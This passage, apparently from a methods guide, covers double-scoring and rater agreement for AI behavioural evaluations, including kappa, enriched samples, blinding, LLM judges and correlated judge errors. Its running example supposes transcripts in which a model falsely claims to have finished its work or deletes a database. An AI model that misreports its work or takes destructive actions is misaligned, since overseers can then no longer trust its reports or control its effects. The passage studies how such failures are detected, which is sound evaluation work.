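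*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) instead reports using StrongREJECT's "released threshold". With a larger judge model, the rubric's verdicts matched human labels on 89.5% of 400 responses in one dataset and 93.0% of 330 in another, ranking second of six evaluators on both. Only 73 of those 330 responses were successes, so an evaluator that never reported a success would have matched the human labels on 78% of them. These results are compatible with the large errors Davis and colleagues found, because the judge model, the responses and the measure of agreement all differed.

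### Subscores and totals

Two raters can agree on a total score while disagreeing on every subscore. If one rater gives a response 5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness, and another gives it 1 and 5, StrongREJECT's formula produces 0.5 for both, even though the raters differ by the full length of the scale on each subscore.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference* reports both the share of outputs on which every criterion matches and the share on which the totals match. Totals always match when every criterion does, so the difference between the two shares is the proportion of outputs on which disagreements cancelled exactly. It also reports the mean absolute error (MAE) of the totals, which reveals partial cancellation when compared with the errors on individual criteria.

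Higher agreement on a total can be real, because random differences between raters partly cancel out. If two raters' differences on four subscores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.5. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, studied 631 student answers that trained raters had scored on several criteria, with an overall score that averages all but one of them. Averaging out random differences helps someone who only wants to compare students' overall performance, but it does not make the individual criteria reliable enough to show what a student did badly.

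A yes/no verdict can also hide disagreements on subscores. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reviewers rate from 0 to 2 how far a response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, and separately how much it helps someone carry it out. Fixed rules turn the two ratings into a verdict. Different ratings can lead to the same verdict, so the benchmark keeps the ratings to make those disagreements visible. If reviewers agreed on the verdicts but not on the ratings, an evaluator could still count violations, but would have weaker grounds for claiming that one model's violations were mostly endorsements and another's were mostly practical help.

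Some scoring rules enlarge disagreements between raters. In the student assessment, a rater who decides that an answer was not a serious attempt must give it the lowest score on every other criterion. StrongREJECT's refusal label has a similar effect. If two raters both consider a response fully specific and convincing but only one labels it a refusal, that rater's total is 0 and the other's is 1. An evaluator who finds a large MAD in such totals should first check agreement on the yes/no label, since a clearer definition of a refusal might remove most of the gap.

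## Which outputs should be scored twice, how many, and under what blinding?

Kappa, correlations and the mean absolute difference all take two sets of scores as given. What they can show depends on how the evaluator obtained the second set. A sound design has these steps, in this order:

1. Write the rubric.
2. Have the scorers practise on outputs that will not count, fix any gaps they find, and freeze the rubric.
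3. Draw the double-scored subset.
4. Hide the first scores and anything else that could sway the second rater.
5. Have the second rater score alone.
6. Compute agreement.
7. Discuss the disagreements.

### Practice and a frozen rubric

Practice exposes gaps in the rubric while they are still easy to fix. If two scorers disagree about whether "that should be on its way" is a claim of finished work, the evaluator can add a rule before anyone scores the 1,200 transcripts. If the rule were added halfway through, the early and late scores would use different definitions. The agreement figures have to exclude the practice outputs, because the scorers have discussed them.

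A Salesforce team followed most of these steps when it tested whether Gemini models could rate recordings of a customer-support voice agent (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026, *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*). Three people first scored the same five recordings separately. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements and agreed how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric, without changing its wording. For the main batch of 209 recordings, the team randomised the order across raters. The raters never saw Gemini's scores and did not know which 57 recordings the team had deliberately damaged with noise, silence and other defects.

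One weakness of the protocol is that the team recorded the agreed interpretations only informally, so nobody else can apply them. The raters also still scored at different levels after five practice recordings. On a five-point scale for speech clarity, one averaged 3.74 and another 4.85.

In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) and a second coder scored 134 interactive systems, such as apps and household devices, from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The second coder, an experienced researcher, worked directly from a frozen codebook without practising first. On one quality, whether a design protects people's idle moments, the two gave the same score to only 46% of the systems. Akhtar gave 44 systems a 0 that the second coder gave a 1. Akhtar had counted any lack of protection as 0, but the codebook reserved 0 for designs that actively fill idle time. Ten practice systems drawn at random would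 have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of those 44.

### Why agreement comes before discussion

If the two raters in the running example discussed their ten disagreements and settled all of them, kappa would rise from 0.68 to 1, but the discussion wouldn't change how well they had read the transcripts the first time. The evaluator wants to know how reliable the labels are on the other 1,000 transcripts, which the primary scorer labelled alone and without discussion. Only the two raters' scores from before their discussion are evidence of that.

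Akhtar computed Krippendorff's alpha from the first round, before clarifying the codebook and settling the remaining 309 disagreements. Alpha ranged from 0.32 for protected idleness to 0.84 for whether a system's physical form invites people to pause.

The second coder first worked from abstracts and other weaker sources, then rescored 49 systems from the full papers. Alpha for protected idleness was 0.67 after the rescoring, but Akhtar did not count this as evidence of reliability, because by then the second coder had seen both sets of scores for the disputed items and the codebook had changed. Showing that a revised rubric is more reliable requires new outputs that neither scorer has discussed.

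### A random draw, or more of the flagged outputs?

A random draw gives every output the same chance of a second score, so agreement in the subset estimates agreement in the full set. But the subset contains few failures. In the running example, the 200 transcripts drawn include only 18 of the 123 that the primary scorer flagged.

Rescoring only the 123 flagged transcripts would show how many flags the second rater disputes, which would be about 41 if the rater confirmed two-thirds of them, as in the random subset. It would not find any failures among the 1,077 transcripts that the primary scorer left unflagged. In the random subset, the second rater marked 4 of 182 such transcripts as failures, and at that rate there would be about 24 among the 1,077. Rescoring only flagged outputs can therefore lower a failure rate but cannot raise it. Kappa would also be uninformative, because it is always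 zero when one rater has given every transcript the same label.

A better compromise is an enriched sample, which takes extra flagged outputs but also some unflagged ones. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 of the 123 flagged transcripts and 100 of the 1,077 others, both at random. If the second rater behaves as before, the counts are roughly those in the first column:

| | Enriched sample | Weighted to the full set |
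|---|---|---|
| Both marked "failure" | 67 | 82.4 |
| Primary scorer only | 33 | 40.6 |
| Second rater only | 2 | 21.5 |
| Neither | 98 | 1,055.5 |
| Percent agreement | 82.5% | 94.8% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Half of the transcripts in the first column are flagged, compared with about a tenth of all 1,200, so the column does not represent the full set. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each transcript by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A flagged transcript had a 100/123 chance and counts as 1.23 transcripts, while an unflagged one had a 100/1,077 chance and counts as 10.77. The evaluator then adds up the weights in each cell and computes kappa from the totals.

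The two kappas happen to be close here. If the second rater had instead confirmed 90 of the flagged transcripts and marked 5 of the others, kappa would have been 0.85 in the enriched sample and 0.74 after weighting.

Weighting works only if every output had a known chance of selection above zero. The chances are unknown when an evaluator picks "interesting" transcripts by hand, and weighting cannot correct for leaving out the borderline cases, because their chance of selection was zero.

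Correlations are just as sensitive to enrichment. In the voice-agent study, the average correlation between pairs of human raters on audio clarity was 0.47 across all 209 recordings. Without the 57 damaged recordings, it fell to 0.07, meaning the raters barely agreed about which ordinary calls sounded clearer. Sayyad and colleagues conclude that the 0.47 measured shared sensitivity to the defects added for the study.

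Enrichment also makes the estimate of missed failures less precise. The enriched sample includes 100 of the primary scorer's flags instead of 18, but only 100 unflagged transcripts instead of 182. With 4 apparent misses in 182 unflagged transcripts, a 95% interval for the number of misses in all 1,077 runs is about 6 to 60. With 2 in 100, it is about 3 to 76. Severity subscores can reduce this loss of precision. An unflagged transcript that the primary scorer gave a severity of 3 is more likely to be a missed failure than one with a severity of 0, so the evaluator can sample more of the high-severity transcripts and weight the results accordingly.

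For most evaluations, a random draw is the better default because it needs no weights and supports every statistic discussed so far. Enrichment is worthwhile when a random draw of practical size would contain too few failures.

### How many outputs?

A simple formula for the standard error of kappa is:

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o) / *n*) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator, the standard error of percent agreement, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015 in the running example. Dividing by 1 − p_e, which is 0.156, makes it more than six times as large, so the standard error of kappa is 0.10. The 95% interval is 0.68 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about 0.48 to 0.87, which ranges from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving the interval's width would take about 800 transcripts.

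Those 800 would have to contain more failures as well. The formula gives very different results for the same 200 transcripts and ten disagreements, depending on how many failures the raters share:

| Failures both raters marked | Kappa | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Suppose the evaluator added 1,000 transcripts to the running example and both raters marked every one "no failure". The sample would be six times as large, but the standard error would fall only from 0.099 to 0.094. The standard error depends mostly on the number of transcripts that at least one rater marked as a failure, which would still be 22.

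It therefore makes sense to plan for a number of failures. The earlier rule of thumb asked for at least ten marked by each rater. To be about 95% sure that a given rater marks ten, the evaluator should draw enough outputs to expect 16:

| Expected failure rate | Outputs to draw at random |
|---|---|
| 8% | 200 |
| 2% | 800 |
| 1% | 1,600 |

The number of outputs in the last row exceeds the total in the running example, and when failures are this rare, an enriched sample is usually the only practical choice.

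The simple formula is also unreliable when failures are few. Suppose two raters score 100 transcripts, agree on 2 failures and disagree about 1 other transcript. Kappa is 0.80 and the formula gives an interval of 0.40 to 1.19, although kappa cannot exceed 1. A bootstrap interval cannot exceed 1 and need not be symmetric. To compute it, the evaluator draws 100 transcripts at random with replacement from the original 100, calculates kappa, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a weighted kappa, the evaluator draws the flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, keeping the original number of each.

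A bootstrap can only reuse the disagreements already in the sample. If two raters agree on everything, every resample that contains a failure has a kappa of 1, so the interval has zero width and overstates certainty when the sample contains just two failures. Kappa is undefined in resamples with no failures, which make up about 5% of resamples in the example with 100 transcripts. A report should state how the evaluator handled them.

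Both methods assume that the outputs are independent, but outputs from the same prompt usually are not. Suppose the 200 transcripts come from 40 prompts, with five runs each. If one prompt produces a confusing tool log, the raters may disagree about all five runs for the same reason. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *r* is the correlation between disagreements on the same prompt. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17, as if there were only 67 transcripts. To account for this, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts, each with all its runs. Taking one run from each of many prompts is better still.

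Sayyad and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling recordings. But their 57 damaged recordings were made from ten originals, each damaged in up to six different ways, so the intervals for the full set are probably too narrow. Resampling the originals, each with all its damaged versions, would have been safer.

### What to hide from the second rater

| Hide | What the second rater might otherwise do |
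|---|---|
| The first score and the reasons for it | Defer to the primary scorer, which inflates agreement |
| The name of the evaluated model | Trust or distrust it because of its developer |
| The condition, such as "after safety training" | Search harder for failures where they seem more likely |
| The hypothesis | Settle doubtful cases in its favour |
| The expected range of scores or failure rate | Adjust the scores until they fit |

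Removing the spreadsheet column that names the model or condition is rarely enough to blind raters, because file names can contain the same information and a model may name itself in its replies. Transcripts sorted by condition also reveal it, so the evaluator should shuffle them. The evaluator should also shuffle an enriched sample and warn raters that its failure rate is not typical, because a rater who expects few failures may start to doubt correct marks. For an LLM judge, the evaluator should read the prompt exactly as the judge receives it, including worked examples and metadata, to check for such clues.

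The second rater still needs all the evidence the rubric refers to. Someone judging whether a model falsely reported finishing its work has to see the tool log, even if the log's format suggests which model produced it.

Reports should state what they hid from the rater, because a reader cannot tell from the word "blinded" whether the rater could not see the first score, the model's name or both. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials with outcomes rated by an assessor reported blinding, but 5 did not describe the method.

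### Does blinding change the scores?

Most of the evidence on blinding comes from medical trials in which an assessor judges an outcome, such as whether a wound is infected. A blinded assessor does not know which treatment the patient received. Researchers have measured the effect of blinding in two ways, and the results conflict.

Some trials have both a blinded and an unblinded assessment of the same outcome. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36% on average, measured by odds ratios (which compare the odds of an outcome under two treatments). In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) made the same comparison for numeric scales and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68%.

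Other studies compare trials that blinded their assessors with separate trials that did not. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) did this for 397 trials with subjective outcomes and found no average difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no average difference for drug side effects. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled both kinds of study. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that treatments looked better without blinding.

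| Source | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* | Within trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Between trials | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

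Pitre and colleagues also give a between-trial figure of 1.04, adjusted for other differences in design, which seems to show that the effect disappears. This figure comes from a single study with the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials as Moustgaard and colleagues' analysis, so it is almost certainly the same evidence.

Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. However, Moustgaard and colleagues point out that we would expect these differences to exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding, not conceal it. Their result is also imprecise, with an interval that just reaches 0.86, the pooled estimate from within trials, but rules out an average as extreme as 0.64. The within-trial studies may also be biased, because researchers may be more likely to pay for two sets of assessments when they already suspect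 a problem.

The within-trial design is closer to a blinded rescore, since both assessors judge the same cases. Its results suggest that blinding does affect subjective judgements, though perhaps less than the early studies found. Deleting a model's name from a transcript is easy, so even a modest effect justifies it. Moustgaard and colleagues also recommend continuing to blind assessors in trials for now.

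The 2012 study also found that the exaggeration came from misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients, so it could occur even when the assessors agreed closely. The same could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose an old and a new model each produce 200 transcripts, and a blinded scorer finds 20 failures for each. An unblinded scorer who expects the new model to be safer misses 6 of its failures and wrongly adds 6 to the old model's count. The two scorers agree on 97% of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.83, but the unblinded scorer reports failure rates of 13% for the old model and 7% for the new one, while the blinded scorer found no difference. Evaluators who compare models or conditions should therefore check whether one scorer records more failures than the other for each model or condition, since a high overall kappa doesn't rule out a false result.

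Tuyttens and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, had students score essentially the same footage twice with different false information about the animals. The scores shifted towards what the students had been led to expect.

Suggestion can also influence LLM judges' scores, although the one direct test here found a small effect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine models images from silent animations of two triangles. In some clips, one triangle coaxes or tricks the other. Three LLM judges scored the models' descriptions from 0 to 5 on how far they attributed intentions to the triangles. At first, the judges' prompt included an expected score range for each clip, such as 4 to 5, based on average scores for human adults.

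Zhang and colleagues then removed the expected ranges and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. For the clips that show intentions, the average score fell from 2.46 to 2.31 in one image format and from 2.33 to 2.25 in another. The main finding held in both formats, with the models' average profile still closer to published results for autistic adults than to those for typically developing adults.

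This experiment isolates one hint, the expected ranges. The judges still knew which clips showed intentions, because the rubric required them to compare each description with the storyline. The expected ranges pulled scores up towards those of typical adults, which worked against the finding that the models fell short. If the study had concluded that the models resembled typical adults, the same hint would have helped to produce that result.

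An evaluator with an LLM judge can repeat this test for any suspect line in the prompt by deleting the line and rescoring the saved outputs. Human raters cannot forget a hint they have read, so the evaluator has to remove it before they start scoring.

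## Should the second score come from another person, the same person later, or a language model?

Suppose the primary scorer in the running example misses a few error messages because they are tired, and becomes stricter as the work goes on. They also misread the rubric, counting "I sent it" as a claim of finished work but not "that's taken care of".

If the same person rescored the transcripts later, the slips and the drift would show up as disagreements, but the misreading would not, because they would repeat it. A second person working from the written rubric could expose all three, unless the primary scorer had taught them the same misreading. An LLM judge could rescore all 1,200 transcripts cheaply, but if the primary scorer is also an LLM, the two may make the same mistakes.

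### The same person, later

Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater scores the same material on separate occasions. Evaluators compute it with the usual statistics, treating the first and second scores as two raters' scores. Careless slips tend to cause disagreements in both directions, while drift in the rater's standard makes the two failure rates differ.

Remembering the first scores can inflate agreement, especially when failures are rare, because a deleted database is easier to remember than an ordinary reply. Suppose the running example's counts came from one person who scored the 200 transcripts twice, marking 18 failures the first time and dropping 6 of those marks the second time. If the scorer had remembered and repeated 9 of the 18 marks, about 3 of the 6 changes would not have happened, and kappa would have been 0.79 instead of 0.68.

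A longer wait before rescoring weakens the scorer's memory but gives their understanding of the rubric more time to change. A couple of weeks may be enough for short, similar transcripts, while striking ones may need longer.

The evaluator should also shuffle the transcripts before the rescore. If the order stayed the same, a mild failure that looked harmless after a severe one would follow it again, and the scorer would reach the same transcripts when tired. Mixing in new transcripts makes it harder for the scorer to tell which ones they have seen before.

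High self-agreement doesn't show that anyone else would agree. A scorer who never counts "that's taken care of" as a claim could have a kappa of 1 with themselves, even if other people would count it. Low self-agreement is more informative, since other people cannot consistently match labels that the scorer cannot reproduce. Evaluators rarely measure self-agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on it for their human raters.

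### A second person

In Akhtar's study of interactive systems, the second coder's scores revealed that Akhtar had misused the 0 score. Akhtar could have rescored the systems many times without noticing the mistake.

The choice of person also matters. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated Krippendorff's alpha for human ratings of news summaries on four qualities, including fluency and relevance. Alpha was between 0.40 and 0.80 among experts and about 0.5 among crowdworkers, but never above 0.25 between the two groups. Comparing one crowdworker's scores with another's would not have shown how differently experts judged the summaries.

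A second rater should therefore learn the task from the written rubric, not from the primary scorer's explanations. If the two settle on an interpretation while practising together, they should add it to the rubric.

### Running the same LLM judge again

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random (sampling), so the same judge can give different scores to the same transcript. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. The judges labelled summaries from SummaC as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles, and compared pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench.

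| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Accuracy on SummaC, single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations.

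Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off makes a judge repeatable but less accurate. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak, because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote has a clearer benefit of 1.2 to 2.5 points.

The last column also shows that repeatable judgments can still be poor. With sampling off, Llama gives the same answers every time but is not much better than guessing. Norman and colleagues likewise found highly repeatable judges that were biased by the order in which they saw the answers.

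These results may not apply to stronger models, such as the Claude judges in the *Bloom* tests, whose scores barely varied.

### Changing the instruction

A judge that gives the same score every time might give a different one if the wording of the instruction changed. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested this on 189 interviews with people who had also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that rates eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 each. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen.

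Lin built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with several other choices:

- *Instruction:* complete the questionnaire for the participant, rate as a psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant reports, answer as the participant would, or use every cue, including tone.
- *Answer format:* digits, letters from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day", or the same letters reversed.
- *Scoring rule:* take the model's most likely answer, or average all the answers weighted by their probabilities.
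- *Scope:* add up eight symptom ratings, or ask for one overall total (in digits only).
- *Transcript:* the participant's words alone, or the whole conversation.

Two raters drawn at random gave opposite screening decisions for 44% of participants, and no participant received the same decision from all 880 raters. Disagreement was still 40% among the 540 raters who were reasonably accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a rater scores a random participant with a positive screen above a random participant without one. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose sensitivity and specificity were also at least 0.70.

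None of this disagreement came from sampling. Lin read the probability that each model gave to each possible answer instead of letting the model pick one at random. When Lin reran 500 of the overall ratings, only one screening decision changed. By comparison, these are the median shares of decisions that changed when two raters differed in a single choice:

| What changed | Decisions changed | Decisions changed when each rater had to select the same number of people |
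|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist instruction instead of the questionnaire's | 7% | 8% |
| Instruction to use tone and other cues | 8% | 11% |
| Instruction to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| One overall rating instead of eight added up | 24% | 15% |
| A different model | 35% | 25% |

The psychiatrist instruction is the closest to a pure rewording, because it changes only who is supposed to be rating. Treating unmentioned symptoms as absent changes the rubric, which partly explains the 21% in that row. Reversing the letters doesn't change the meaning, but it altered about as many decisions.

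If the judge uses sampling, the evaluator has to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the prompt's wording. Suppose two runs of the same prompt give different labels to 4 of the 200 transcripts, and a run with a reworded prompt differs from the first on 14. Sampling would account for roughly 4 of those 14 differences, and the wording for about 10. Running each version of the prompt several times makes this estimate more precise.

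Of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, 38 were unavoidable because some raters flagged far more people than others. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). But among 100 people, 30 of them with positive screens, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the positives, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in the summed symptom ratings, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Lin's published figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.34 for consistency but only 0.11 for absolute agreement.

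Lin used 40 participants' questionnaire results to reset each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. On the remaining participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. The raters still ranked people differently, which changing the cut-offs cannot fix.

Low agreement across rewordings was a useful warning sign, since agreement correlated with AUC at 0.71. Internal consistency, or how closely a rater's eight symptom ratings moved together, correlated with AUC at only 0.02. But choosing each model's most stable configuration was no better than using the default, which was the questionnaire's own wording with digits. In 86 new interviews, the most stable configuration beat the default for 5 of the 11 models. Disagreement among the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 was again 40%.

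The models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first, so stronger judges may vary less. Lin deliberately used a broad range of configurations, but a narrower set of 44 clinically defensible raters still disagreed about 31% of participants. No clinicians read the transcripts, so the study cannot show whether people would have agreed more.

### Two judges with the same blind spot

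Suppose 20 of 200 transcripts are true failures. In 10 of them, a tool returned a success code but the next line of its log reports that no records changed. Two LLM judges each find 10 of the 20 failures and raise no false alarms, so each is right on 95% of the transcripts. Their kappa depends on which failures they miss:

| Failures both judges missed | Failures at least one judge found | Each judge's accuracy | Kappa |
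|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 12 | 95% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 95% | 1.00 |

The first row shows the result expected if the two judges' misses were unrelated. In the last row, both judges treat a success code as proof that the work was done, so they miss the same 10 failures. Kappa rises to 1 although neither judge has improved, and the second judge finds none of the failures that the first missed.

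LLMs also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Tempting wrong options may explain part of this. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, regardless of company.

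Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In a behavioural evaluation, a judge that resembles the evaluated model might overlook that model's failures in the same way.

Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge identified the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 for the study's ten open-weight judges. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the open-weight judges barely changed the frontier judges' error correlations.

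Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when their errors are correlated. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, fewer than 1% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong. With an error correlation of 0.56, agreement reduces the chance of error only from 8% to about 5%.

The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.07, so mixing the two kinds gave more independent evidence, but the open-weight judges were much less accurate. On those 400 pairs, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

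Automated judges of different kinds may still make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLMs with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, and reports that the errors of the two kinds were correlated. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Shared training and overly literal reading could explain this, but so could disagreement among the human raters.

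### Can a model stand in for a human rater?

An LLM judge does not have to be perfect to replace a person, since people disagree too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that compares the model with each human rater in turn:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 outputs, and the LLM labels it too.
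2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each output, the evaluator checks whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of outputs on which the LLM did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the LLM's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the LLM, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
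5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose the LLM does better on 12 of 100 outputs, the person does better on 15, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the LLM's share is 0.85 and the person's is 0.88. The LLM wins with an allowance of 0.15 (p ≈ 0.01) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09). The evaluator therefore has to choose and justify the allowance before seeing the results.

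The basic test is unsafe when failures are rare, because a judge that never reports a failure can do well on it. Suppose such a judge is compared with three people who agree with one another about as well as the raters in the running example. One person marks 18 of 200 transcripts as failures, and the other two support 12 of those marks and reject 6. The judge does worse than that person on 12 transcripts, better on 6 and the same on 182. It therefore does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.94 of the transcripts, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 0.97. That difference is small enough for the judge to win the comparison even with the strictest suggested allowance.

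Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a weighted version that gives each label the same total weight. If the other two people marked 16 transcripts as failures in total, the gap in the example grows from 0.03 to 0.36 in the person's favour, and the judge fails. An evaluation of rare failures should always use the weighted version.

A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), corrects for chance by using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the LLM's label, and compares alpha before and after. The LLM passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. The same people don't have to label every output. In the example above, the judge that never marks a failure would reduce alpha from 0.68 to about 0.31, while the test allows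 a drop of only about 0.03.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompting method, they passed in 95. Every model passed at judging restaurant reviews and none passed at judging persuasiveness, so passing one task is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

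Both tests take the human raters as the standard. Omar and colleagues point out that no test based on human labels can reveal a bias that the people and the model share. They also recommend testing only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree. Two LLMs could also both pass and still miss the same failures, so an LLM that has passed may be able to replace a human scorer but still be a poor check on another LLM.

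### Which second rater suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable second score |
|---|---|
| The scorer applied the same standard throughout | The same person, after a wait and in a new order |
| Someone else would find the same failures using the written rubric | A person who learned the task from the rubric alone |
| The LLM judge's labels do not depend on chance or phrasing | The same judge, with several wordings and several runs of each |
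| The comparison between models does not depend on the choice of judge | LLM judges from other developers, including some whose errors differ from the first judge's |
| The LLM judge can replace a human scorer | At least three people, with the weighted alternative annotator test or AltRA-Test |

If an evaluator can run only one check on a published failure rate, a second person should usually do it. This is especially important when the primary scorer is an LLM, because another LLM is more likely than a person to make the same mistakes.

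## What can results from a single scorer support?

Suppose the evaluator in the running example had skipped the double-scored subset and published only the result for the other 1,000 transcripts, of which the primary scorer marked 105 (10.5%) as failures. That figure would be a single-scorer baseline, which is a reference result from one scorer who scored each output once, with no check of agreement. It depends on how often the model fails, but also on the scorer's sensitivity and specificity:

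observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the failures the scorer found, and the second is the false alarms. Very different combinations produce 10.5%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate | Correct failure marks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6% | 6 | 99 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 8.6% | 78 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 16.1% | 97 | 8 |

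In the top row, the model hardly ever fails and nearly all the marks are wrong. In the bottom row, the model fails in about one transcript in six, and the scorer missed 64 failures. With 105 marks in 1,000 transcripts, the usual 95% interval for the share of transcripts marked is 8.6% to 12.4%. If the same share were marked in 100,000 transcripts, the interval would shrink to 10.3% to 10.7%, but all three rows would still fit.

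False alarms usually distort a failure rate more than misses do. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) makes this point for medical tests. The middle row has 914 non-failures and only 86 failures, so lowering specificity by one percentage point adds about nine false alarms, while lowering sensitivity by the same amount adds about one miss.

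An evaluator who can justify bounds on the scorer's error rates can also bound the true rate. If sensitivity is at least 0.60 and specificity at least 0.90, an observed rate of 10.5% means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17.5%.

If a scorer is poor enough, the observed failure rate depends almost not at all on the true rate. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves out something from the consultation. The best of eight simple judge designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a fact removed and 6.5% of the complete notes. A clinic using this judge to measure omissions would get nearly the same rate whether none or all of its notes had one. The same judge was good at telling notes with added or altered content from correct ones, so a scorer's sensitivity to one type of failure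 may not carry over to another.

If evaluators know the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the formula for the true rate. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) gives this correction for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate both figures for LLM judges. Evaluators cannot estimate either figure from one scorer's labels alone.

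### How many raters would be enough?

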